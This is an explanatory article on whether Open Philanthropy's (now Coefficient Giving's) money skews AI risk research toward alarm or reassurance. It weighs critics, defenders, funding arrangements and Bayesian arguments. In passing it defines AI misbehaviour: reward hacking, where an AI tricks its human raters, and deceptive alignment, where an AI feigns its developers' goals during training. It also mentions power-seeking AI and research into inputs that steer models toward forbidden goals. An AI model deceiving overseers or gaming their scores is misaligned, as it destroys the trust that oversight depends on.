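# Open Philanthropy-funded research that reported low AI risk or long timelines

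## The funder and the ways research is tied to it

Open Philanthropy is a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco and one of the largest funders of research on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). It has operated under the name Coefficient Giving since November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Some critics say this money biases research towards alarm, because a funder that worries about AI will tend to hire and support people who share that worry. Its defenders respond by citing several studies, funded by Open Philanthropy or written by its staff, that reported a low risk from AI or estimated that powerful AI was decades away. Other critics say the money favoured low estimates of risk. Whether any of these views holds up depends on what Open Philanthropy paid for and what the researchers found in each case.

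### History and money

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Open Philanthropy's staff still investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures supplies the money, so the same grant can appear under either name. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute*, for example, records a $6,305,675 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions.

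Open Philanthropy announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025, explaining that it wanted to direct money for many donors instead of mainly one (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It told the press that it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014 and was turning its programmes into funds that other philanthropists could join (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) put 2025 giving at over $1 billion, of which over $200 million, roughly a fifth, came from donors other than Good Ventures. For research done before 2024, "the funder" in practice means one couple's fortune and the staff who advise them on spending it.

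AI is one of many causes the organisation funds, alongside malaria vaccines, farm animals and housing reform. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, trace the AI work to 2015, when few philanthropists were interested in it. In 2016 the organisation estimated at least a 10% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. It still thought good outcomes were the most likely. Berger told Smith (2026), in an interview for *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the organisation saw the probability as low in those years but thought the outcome would be so big that it deserved attention anyway. Smith also notes that the organisation's roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, have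 made it a target for people in the AI industry who think safety fears are overblown.

The funder's spending on AI risk was modest for a long time and then grew quickly. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a programme page from before the renaming, gives a running total of more than 320 grants and $450 million. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people for the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Other funders are smaller. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists planned giving for 2026 of $100 million by Macroscopic Ventures and $20–40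 million by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Many of the studies in dispute predate this growth in Coefficient Giving's spending, so its present weight is a poor guide to its weight in 2020 or 2021.

Its opinions have also changed. In the same 2026 update from Coefficient Giving, the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking wrote that people who took short timelines seriously were "looking increasingly correct", and described a team that plans specifically for transformative AI within a few years. A researcher who reports long timelines today therefore disagrees with the funder more sharply than one who did so in 2020. In a reading list from October 2024, Open Philanthropy said it had no "institutional view" on AI and stressed that its staff and grantees often disagree. That may well be true of the details, but an organisation can lean one way without an official position, and most of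 the writings it chose for the list's section on risk argue for concern.

*One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a November 2026 New York Times article about Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. In early 2025 Moskovitz and his wife moved the stake, now worth billions, into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from a sale. Studies published between the investment and the transfer therefore date from a time when the funder's main donors stood to gain from an AI company's success. It is hard to say whether this would have favored research that reported low AI risk. Investors in AI usually have reason to want the public calm, but Moskovitz has said that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down, and the newspaper describes him as the biggest funder of nonprofits devoted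 to AI safety.

### Four funding links

"Funded by Open Philanthropy" can describe a report by a salaried employee or a paper from an institute that received a grant for something else. Nearly all cases fall under four arrangements, which give the funder very different amounts of control.

Staff reports are the research most closely tied to the funder, which picks the author, pays the salary and will probably use the result. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written while Joe Carlsmith was an Open Philanthropy employee, estimated a roughly 5% chance that AI systems seeking power would bring about an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith raised the estimate to above 10% a year later. If Open Philanthropy pressed researchers to exaggerate risk, its own staff would feel the pressure first, so a low estimate from an employee is some evidence against such pressure.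 But a staff report may only record what the organisation already believed, in which case it is good evidence of the funder's opinions but poor evidence of how the funder treats outsiders who disagree with them.

Commissioning an outside review makes its conclusion somewhat more independent of the funder. Open Philanthropy recommended a contract of $231,000 with Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, for experienced forecasters to review Carlsmith's report and make their own predictions on the same questions. Open Philanthropy chose the report and set the questions, but it could not know what the forecasters would predict, and it could have obtained mere confirmation for less money. The weakness of this kind of evidence is that outsiders can see the reviews that come out, as this one did in October 2023, but cannot count any that stayed private, whatever their results. Open Philanthropy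 says on its page about the contract that it only occasionally publishes pages for contractor agreements.

With a project grant, the funder judges a proposal and the grantee then does the work. Any bias is most likely to enter at the start, when the funder chooses which questions and applicants to support. Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) $150,000 to bring together forecasters who disagreed about the risk from AI and find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the resulting structured debate among 22 generalist forecasters and subject experts. The sceptics' low initial estimates are easy to misread. The project needed sceptics, and FRI recruited people who already disagreed about the danger, so those estimates are not evidence about whether Open Philanthropy's money shifts what researchers conclude. The sceptics' inclusion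 does show that Open Philanthropy would pay for them to argue their case at length.

General support is the loosest link, because the grantee receives money for its work as a whole and decides for itself what to study. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* records two such grants in February 2025, worth $10,080,000 over three years. The funder has little say over any single paper, but an organisation that depends on one donor has to think about renewal whenever it publishes. A cut in support after an institute publishes unwelcome findings would be a bad sign, while an increase would weaken the charge that the funder punishes such findings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, received a three-year renewal of $68 million in 2026, which Coefficient Giving describes as more than double its previous four years of support. But the renewal rewards Epoch's work as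 a whole, so it does not show what the grantmakers thought of any one paper.

These labels can overlap. Even Open Philanthropy's "general support" for FRI had a stated purpose, to advance the science of forecasting and make it more useful for policy. One organisation can also have several links to the funder. FRI's chief scientist, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, received planning money in October 2021, and the $6.3 million followed in December 2022. The grants for the debate and for general support were separate. FRI's best-known study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), ran in 2022 between the first two of those awards, and its report acknowledges other donors. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from FRI's status as an Open Philanthropy grantee that Open Philanthropy paid for the tournament.

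Someone who searches only Open Philanthropy's AI grants will miss most of the money that FRI received. The $150,000 for the debate was listed under the AI risk programme, but the general support was listed under a separate forecasting programme.

### What counts as a low result

In this dispute, a low result is a finding that suggests AI is less dangerous or further off than the most worried observers believe. People on both sides use the idea loosely, without distinguishing between four kinds of work.

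One kind of finding is a low probability of catastrophe, such as Carlsmith's 5%, and another is a long timeline. A timeline is a forecast of when AI with a given level of capability will exist. Forecasters give either the probability that it will exist by a certain date or a median year, by which they think it is as likely as not to exist. The two are easy to confuse, but someone who gives transformative AI a 10% chance by 2036 may have a median of 2045 or 2090.

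Slower measured progress is different again, because it concerns existing systems. Researchers may find that AI is improving less quickly than others claimed, or that a current model does no measurable harm. Berger and Oehlsen cite a paper from RAND, a policy research organisation they have funded, which found that the language models of the time did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. Applying that finding to later models requires an argument about how fast the relevant abilities grow.

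The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, studies AI largely as a matter of national security. Work on ordinary policy problems, such as computer chips or military procurement, does not necessarily estimate the chance of catastrophe. It can show that a funder pays for more than warnings of catastrophe, but it should not be counted as a finding that AI is safe.

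A forecaster with a longer AI timeline can still see a higher risk of catastrophe by a given date. That risk is the probability that sufficiently powerful AI exists by then, multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if it does. Suppose one forecaster thinks such AI is 90% likely by 2040 but gives it only a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe. The risk by 2040 is 0.9 × 0.01, or just under 1%. A second forecaster thinks the AI is only 20% likely by 2040 but gives it a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. The risk is then 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, more than ten times the first forecaster's figure. (Both calculations assume that any catastrophe follows quickly.) If the second forecaster thinks the AI is 90% likely by 2100, the risk by that date is 45%, with no change in how dangerous they think AI is. A low risk estimate for an early date may therefore reflect confidence in safety or only an expectation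 of delay, and readers can't tell which from the estimate alone.

Carlsmith builds the estimate in this way, as a chain of six premises. The first is that AI systems capable of planning and of gaining power become feasible by 2070, and each later premise assumes the earlier ones are true. The estimate covers only one route to disaster, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have, so a low number would not show that the overall risk from AI is low. Berger and Oehlsen worry about at least two other routes, deliberate misuse of AI and change so rapid that it overwhelms governments and armies.

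Whether an estimate counts as "low" also depends on whose estimates it is compared with and when it was made. Carlsmith called the 5% chance of such a scenario "disturbingly substantive", and it is very high compared with the risk from most hazards. It is low only compared with the estimates of people who are more worried. Berger and Oehlsen recall that Open Philanthropy's 2016 forecast of a 10% chance by 2036 felt very bold when it was made. By the time they wrote their essay, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the median arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, at June 2033. A forecast that looked alarmist in one decade could therefore look complacent in the next. To tell whether a funder rewarded or resisted an opinion, one has to compare it with what informed people thought at the time.

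Studies also differ in whether they estimate the risk of extinction or of existential catastrophe. In the XPT, extinction meant the human population falling below 5,000. Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction but also, for instance, a future in which billions of people live under AI systems that they can never again control. A forecaster can give extinction 1% and existential catastrophe 10% without contradiction, so a gap between one study's extinction figure and another's catastrophe figure may not reflect a real disagreement.

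Many of the lowest figures come from superforecasters, whom Open Philanthropy describes as people with a strong track record of making accurate predictions. The studies usually compare them with domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of the risk in question. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, such as elections and economic figures, where they could learn from their mistakes. The questions about AI extend to 2070, 2100 and beyond, and no one has a track record of predicting that far ahead.

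## The view that the money produces alarm

The most persuasive criticism of Open Philanthropy is that one worried donor has paid for so many of the institutes, policy fellowships and reporting jobs concerned with AI that the public takes the donor's opinion for the agreed view of independent experts. The public would then get a distorted picture even if everyone involved were honest. People with very different politics have made this claim, the alarm charge, in Washington's arguments about AI since 2023.

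### The critics and their evidence

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for Fortune. Senator Chuck Schumer was leading Congress's inquiry into AI rules, and each of his three main lieutenants had a funded fellow working on AI or a related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Politico's reporters linked the fellows to "a powerful influence network" that wanted Washington to concentrate on long-term risks. Critics feared that Congress would then neglect more immediate rules restraining tech companies. The arrangement was legal, since a 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay people who work in government.

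Politico covered RAND that December because RAND had helped the White House draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Senator Ted Cruz followed up in a letter to RAND's president, released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He said that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risk, and that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress. RAND's spokesperson said it had made initial recommendations for some provisions. If Cruz is right, this is good evidence that a grantee influenced policy, but not that the grant changed what RAND's researchers found, which Cruz did not claim. His main complaint was about government censorship. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI; most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

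These early critics agreed that the money produced alarm about AI, but they disagreed about how that alarm would affect regulation. Politico's sources thought talk of distant catastrophe would help the big AI companies avoid regulation, while Cruz thought it would lead to regulation that protected those companies from competitors.

Much of the documentation comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports Weiss-Blatt's estimate that a few donors had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. Weiss-Blatt concluded that the movement was "top down" and had no grassroots.

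In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, Weiss-Blatt goes further and argues that effective altruists used global poverty to attract recruits they hoped to convert to worrying about AI. The evidence is a doctoral dissertation and many old forum posts. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, wrote in 2012 that existential risk "dwarfed" poverty relief for anyone who took the arguments seriously. Scott Alexander, a blogger who supports AI risk charities, agreed in 2015 that people should be "kind of quiet about it" in public. The posts show that some leading figures cared more about AI than the movement's public material suggested. But they concern how the movement presented itself to newcomers, and none describes how a funded study reached its result.

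In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, turned Weiss-Blatt's research into a political slogan, blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. He said that "propaganda money" had reshaped the national debate, and cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for the gap to show what effect the donations had. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it saw enormous potential in AI and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its concern about the risks.

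Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, objected that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the extinction scenarios that rich donors discuss. That was a good reply in 2025 but is weaker now. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But by then the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were also issuing prominent warnings, so the result cannot be attributed to philanthropy alone.

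The attacks intensified sharply in September 2026. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported on 15 September that senior voices in the Trump administration had targeted effective altruism that week. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, who runs research at the Pentagon, called its ideology "dangerous". On Fox News's website, *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) relayed critics' claims of a coordinated campaign and highlighted Coefficient Giving's planned spending on AI. Two days later, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) argued that the groups issuing warnings had backing from Anthropic's friends. In October, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown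 Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in a student newspaper, alleged a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown through philanthropies, research nonprofits and political committees. Most of this criticism is about ideology and campaigning. Hegseth and Michael object to what effective altruists believe, which is a separate question from whether a funded study's numbers are correct.

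### Four ways the money could work

The simplest way for a funder to produce alarm is to choose the topics. If it pays mainly for research on one danger, it will get a large literature on that danger, even if every paper is sound. The answers could still be alarming or reassuring. Substantial funding for AI's more ordinary problems, or for questions likely to get a reassuring answer, would count against this explanation.

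The civil-society group AlgorithmWatch argues in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that fear of superintelligence already influences where resources go. It cites $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to safety research focused on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It also lists grants from OpenAI and a programme backed by several governments.

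Open Philanthropy's call for technical research is better evidence. In the *Request for Proposals*, which offered about $40 million over five months in 2025, the staff named misalignment as the risk they had in mind, meaning that AI systems pursue goals no one gave them and harm people as a result. They listed 21 research areas, marked eight as favourites and told applicants that they might have to connect their proposals to the funder's motivations. They also admitted that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", and they called this kind of misalignment speculative. A researcher who mainly wanted to study job losses or discrimination had little reason to apply.

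Some of the questions left room for a reassuring answer. The staff asked, for example, when reward hacking of human oversight happens in practice, meaning that an AI system tricks its human raters into giving it scores it doesn't deserve, and how serious it is. The answers could be "rarely" and "not very". Other areas were less neutral. One that the staff favoured was the search for inputs that make a model pursue goals its developers had clearly tried to prevent. A team that finds such an input can write a paper about it, but it has much less to report if it searches for months and finds none. Work of this kind will therefore mostly yield alarming findings, though those findings may be real.

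The staff also set a high bar for conceptual research on the risks from powerful AI, where a sceptic would most naturally have applied. But they set the same bar for bold new plans to align superintelligent systems, so they were not singling out sceptics. In 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found AI safety initiatives, opened with "The world is not ready for transformative AI." Someone who doubted that would have trouble writing an application, though the call is meant to start new projects, not to commission findings.

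A funder can also choose people who already share its worry, so it doesn't need to pressure them. In that case, grantees would be alarmed before their first payment and would change their minds little afterwards. If grantees' opinions varied as much as those of equally expert people without grants, that would be evidence against this explanation.

The critics' main example is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology fellows in government and think tanks. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon began with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues that fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies that matter to their funder.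 Horizon says it takes no policy positions and does not screen applicants for ideology. The newspaper's reporting partly supports Horizon, since the institute had placed nine fellows with Republican congressional offices and six with Democratic ones, and some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

Ben Buchanan, an AI expert whom the Biden White House hired under the 1970 law, defends such appointments in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. He says he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff. In any case, congressional fellows advise on laws and do not usually estimate the probability of catastrophe, so Horizon is some evidence of who has politicians' attention but much weaker evidence of who gets research grants.

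More subtly, researchers who hope for a renewal may guess what the funder wants. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If such dependence distorts findings, researchers should report higher risks after winning a grant than before, and findings from the most dependent institutes should be the most skewed toward high risk. Researchers would also publish findings of low risk late, with heavy qualifications, or not at all. Grant renewals after unwelcome findings would be evidence against this explanation.

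Guesswork of this kind would do the most damage to the research itself, and the critics have the least evidence for it. Neither Cruz nor Weiss-Blatt nor Lazzaro produces an altered draft, a suppressed paper or a researcher who admits to having shaded an estimate. (A researcher who guessed correctly might leave no trace, of course.)

Open Philanthropy has made some effort to signal that it wants disagreement. In 2023 it held a contest for essays that could change its views on AI timelines and risk, which drew 135 submissions. Schukraft (2023) announced the winners and a separate $75,000 prize for FRI's report on the XPT, recognising it as a challenge to the outlook behind the organisation's AI grants. FRI had already done the work, so the prize shows that Open Philanthropy was willing to reward such a challenge, not that it had encouraged one. The prize was also small, and a researcher might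 learn more about what the funder valued from where the $36 million went.

Publicity can alarm the public without changing the research. Funded researchers may report a mixture of findings, but the public will hear only the frightening ones if journalists and campaigners pass on no others. If this explains the alarm, frightening papers from funded institutes should get far more coverage than reassuring papers of the same quality. If frightening papers from researchers with no link to the funder got just as much coverage, the press's usual preference for bad news would be the better explanation.

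The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of reporters it places at Bloomberg, the Guardian, NBC News and other outlets. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* lists Open Philanthropy among four donors to the centre and reports that fellows later wrote stories amplifying the donors' concerns. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, from the partisan newsletter Dossier, states the theory most bluntly: "He who pays for the beat will, given enough time, shape the beat." Showing that the money changed the coverage would require comparing the fellows' stories with those of other reporters on the same beat.

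Weiss-Blatt adds that AI safety organisations study how to tailor messages about human extinction to people's political party, age and education. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) complains that a documentary treated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI extinction, as the equal of the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) sees an organised media strategy behind the publicity for a programmer's resignation from Anthropic, but accepts that the programmer's fears seemed heartfelt. Neither the film nor the resignation is evidence of how funded research reaches the public.

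Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, has played down the value of publicity. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he credits most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people who worked behind the scenes for years, rather than to "splashy public communications". But he adds that earlier writings on AI risk had influenced many of those people, which is close to the critics' view.

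### Three strengths of the claim

Critics tend not to distinguish between claims of very different strength. The strongest is that every funded result is alarming. None of these critics states this outright, but phrases such as "propaganda money" suggest it. A single reassuring study by a funded researcher is enough to refute it, and RAND's paper on biological attacks is one.

A more careful critic would say that funded results lean toward alarm. Testing that claim requires a comparison, so neither a few exceptions nor a list of frightening papers can settle it. Suppose that 80 out of 100 funded studies report a high risk. The funded work leans toward alarm if equally skilled researchers without the funding report a high risk in only 50 out of 100 studies of the same questions, but not if they also report it in 80. Even a real gap would not show that the money caused it, since people who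 were already worried may be the most likely to apply. Cruz, Sacks and Weiss-Blatt offer no such count. The 2025 call for proposals does support a narrower claim, that the questions Open Philanthropy funds tend to be about danger.

It is also possible that the funded research is balanced but its alarming findings get amplified. If a funder paid for ten frightening papers and ten reassuring ones, but senators and newspaper readers only heard about the frightening ones, the critics would be right that the public debate was skewed but wrong to blame the research. Most of their evidence, from the congressional fellows to the Tarbell reporters, concerns this amplification. To answer it, a defender of the funder would have to show that the reassuring papers also found an audience, not just that they exist.

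## The view that funded low estimates refute the charge

Open Philanthropy has repeatedly funded research that reported low AI risk or long timelines, published some of it under its own name and given prizes for more. Its defenders conclude that the charge that it funds research to frighten people is false, because a funder with that aim would have little reason to pay for reassuring research. They are right about one version of the charge, but their argument is much weaker against the others.

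### Who makes the argument

Few people have made this argument in print. Its main advocate is Open Philanthropy, which has an interest in the conclusion. Berger and Oehlsen write that the organisation supports experts who disagree with it and with each other, so that the best ideas can win out over time. Their main example is a pair of papers on biological weapons that Politico discussed in 2024. One found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens. The other, the RAND paper, found no substantial increase in risk. Berger and Oehlsen acknowledge that the two papers studied somewhat different conditions. They also say only that Open Philanthropy had funded the groups that produced the papers, not that it had paid for the papers themselves.

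Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog in November 2024, made the broader claim that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with the basic premises of its work on global catastrophes, including some who doubted that AI posed a risk on that scale at all. He linked to one example but gave no list, and some of those hundreds presumably think the danger is greater than Open Philanthropy does. In the same post he warned readers not to treat a grant as an endorsement of everything the recipient believes. That warning is sensible, but it weakens the defence, because if a grant doesn't signal agreement, a grant to a sceptic reveals little about what the funder hopes to hear.

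Outside the organisation, the argument appears mostly in forum comments. One critic accused Open Philanthropy of buying science to justify a ban on open-source AI. A commenter replied that it had also funded a paper arguing that AI is not an important contributor to biological risk, and that the critic had apparently left this paper out. The omission may have been unfair, but it could also mean that fewer people had seen the reassuring paper than the alarming ones.

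Another defence of AI safety groups examines their accusers. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 Twitter posts and traced much of the hostility to accounts tied to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House. Johnston accepts that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism, including the well-funded groups that warn about AI. The accusers' motives may be a good reason to check their claims carefully, but have no bearing on whether funded research leans toward alarm.

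### Why a worried funder might pay for doubt

The defence is more convincing if Open Philanthropy had a reason to want unwelcome findings. The likeliest reason is that a funder with hundreds of millions of dollars to spend on a danger needs to know if it has misjudged it. Muehlhauser also pointed out in 2024 that AI was a minority of Open Philanthropy's work and that global health had received far more money. If the risk from AI turned out to be small, the organisation could spend the money elsewhere, which an institute devoted entirely to AI risk could not do. This argument has become weaker as the AI budget has grown, and it never applied to the staff of the AI programmes, whose jobs depend on the danger being real.

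The 2023 essay contest served the same purpose. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* records $225,000 in prizes. According to Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the two first prizes were worth $50,000 each. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one for arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. They pointed to low interest rates, reasoning that people who expected either enormous wealth or extinction would save less, which would raise rates. Quintin Pope won the other for arguing that human evolution gives no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in an AI system's abilities that its good behaviour fails to keep up with. A second prize of $37,500 went to David Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. Deceptive alignment means that an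 AI system pretends during training to share its developers' goals.

The judges could reward essays they disagreed with, and Schukraft explains that they liked some entries for arguing crisply for conclusions they rejected. Some readers feared that Open Philanthropy had stopped worrying about AI just as the problem became urgent. One of the organisers replied that the judges had wanted the best challenges to their own views, so it was no surprise that the winners were more sceptical than the judges. The essays had not changed the judges' views much.

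The contest is good evidence that Open Philanthropy would pay for sceptical arguments and publicise them. It is weaker evidence about ordinary grants, because entrants knew the funder wanted its views challenged. A researcher who gets an inconvenient result halfway through a three-year grant has no such assurance. Berger and Oehlsen also cite the $75,000 prize for the XPT, but the prize rewarded work that Open Philanthropy had not funded.

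Repeated grants are better evidence than prizes, since the funder can read the grantee's earlier work before it pays again. Before the much larger renewal of 2026, Open Philanthropy lists grants to Epoch AI of $1.96 million and $6.9 million for general support and $188,558 for "worldview investigations" related to AI. Those sums are too large to be token gestures. But Epoch's director has noted that some well-known forecasts of very rapid AI progress rely heavily on its research, so even a funder that wanted alarming conclusions might have found Epoch worth supporting.

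A cynic could add that a funder seeking to influence governments needs to look impartial, and can do so fairly cheaply by funding some sceptical research. Low estimates are therefore possible even under a biased funder, though they should be less common than under a neutral one.

### What one low result proves

One low result refutes the claim that every funded result is alarming, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that funded results tend to be alarming.

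Some invented numbers show how much less. Suppose that a given study has a 30% chance of a low result if its funder is biased toward alarm and a 60% chance if its funder is neutral. Someone who thinks bias is as likely as not can imagine 200 such studies, with biased funders paying for 100 and neutral funders for the other 100. The biased funders get 30 low results and the neutral funders get 60. Of the 90 low results, 30 come from biased funders, so after seeing one low result this person should put the probability of bias at 30/90, or 33%. The same calculation in the form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, is:

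P(biased | low result) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.15 / 0.45 ≈ 33%

A fall from 50% to 33% is meaningful, but it leaves a one-in-three chance that the funder is biased. After the same low result, a critic who began 80% sure of bias would still be 67% sure. A second low result would bring the 33% down to 20%, but only if the two studies were independent and nobody had picked them because they were low. A defender who relies on the low results also has to count the alarming ones. On the same numbers, the biased funders get 70 alarming results and the neutral funders get 40, so one alarming result raises a 50% belief in bias to 70/110, or 64%.

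The same method works for all three versions of the charge. Each row of this table starts from a 50% belief in one version, and all the numbers are invented.

| Version of the charge | Chance of a low result if the charge is true | Chance of a low result if it is false | Belief in the charge after one low result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every funded result is alarming | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Funded results lean toward alarm | 30% | 60% | 33% |
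| Alarming results get amplified | 60% | 60% | 50% |

The last row stays the same because amplification happens after the research is finished. Whether campaigners and journalists later ignore a study does not affect how likely it is to find a low risk. According to Fortune (2025), Weiss-Blatt documents hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or even a moratorium on it. A reassuring paper does not change what those groups tell the public unless somebody passes it on.

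Open Philanthropy's own essays are a small example. Berger and Oehlsen mention the RAND paper to show that grantees disagree, but their new evidence of AI's dangers is its rapid progress in virology. The next essay in the series, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), opens with AI systems outperforming human experts on virology tasks and argues that efforts to reduce the risks are badly underfunded. Anyone who read both essays would probably come away more worried, and would have seen the reassuring paper mentioned only as a sign of the funder's open-mindedness.

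One innocent explanation for this emphasis is that the RAND paper tested older models. In February 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic said their models were approaching the companies' risk thresholds for help with designing biological weapons. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey 2025), which RAND itself published that December, argued that flawed safety assessments had created a false sense of security. By then, an essay that gave the older finding equal prominence might have misled its readers. The existence of the low result does not help show whether the emphasis was selective publicity or an honest response to new evidence, since the two can look much the same from outside.

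### Staff reports and independent grantees

How much a low estimate should change someone's mind also depends on who produced it. A funder that wanted alarming results would rarely let its own staff publish a reassuring report. If a biased funder's staff had a 10% chance of reporting a low estimate, and a neutral funder's staff had a 60% chance, one low staff report would reduce a 50% belief that the funder is biased to about 14%.

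A funder that strongly wanted alarming results would still have trouble preventing a low one from an institute with general support. If the chance of a low result is 50% under a biased funder and 60% under a neutral one, a low result reduces a 50% belief that the funder is biased to only about 45%. These numbers are also invented, but a low result is still the strongest evidence against interference where the funder had the most power to interfere.

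Staff reports are therefore the better evidence on whether Open Philanthropy set out to produce alarm, though they show little about how it treats outsiders. A low staff estimate can also suit a funder worried about AI. Open Philanthropy could publish Carlsmith's 5% estimate without weakening its case for spending on AI safety, because a 5% chance of existential catastrophe would justify a great deal of spending.

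A low estimate from an independent grantee is better evidence on whether the money makes outsiders cautious, particularly if the grantee expected the funder to dislike it and published anyway. Epoch's director has written that Epoch has complete editorial control and has turned down topics that Open Philanthropy's staff suggested. He has a grant to protect, so his statement is not conclusive, but he could have avoided the subject.

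Even renewing a grant after an unwelcome paper only shows that the funder tolerated that kind of disagreement. In the replies to Muehlhauser's post, one critic agreed that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with people who criticised it. The critic thought this was much less true of Good Ventures, which supplies most of the money, and guessed that public criticism of Moskovitz could affect whether a grant went through. If so, a researcher could safely report that AI risk is low and still have reason to avoid criticising Moskovitz.

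## The view that the money favoured reassurance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, makes the opposite accusation to Weiss-Blatt's. He thinks Open Philanthropy was far too calm about AI until late 2022, that grantees and hired forecasters told it what it wanted to hear, and that the low estimates were part of the problem. Documents from the period support much of what he says about the funder's timelines. They fit less well with his account of its views on risk and its spending, and there is very little evidence that anyone skewed a forecast to please it.

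### Yudkowsky's argument

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong on 20 December 2025, Yudkowsky (2025) asked readers to check a belief he had been repeating in private. He believed that two opinions had controlled Open Philanthropy's AI funding before ChatGPT's release in November 2022: that AI with human-level abilities was probably at least 30 years away, and that the chance of AI ruining humanity's future was at most 10%. His examples were a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then on the funder's staff, with a median of about 2050, and Carlsmith's 5% estimate.

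His only first-hand evidence is his recollection that people from Open Philanthropy told him in person that the two reports represented its view, and that his own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), should expect funding decisions to be based on roughly those premises. He doesn't say who told him or when. He also has a stake, since MIRI was seeking the money.
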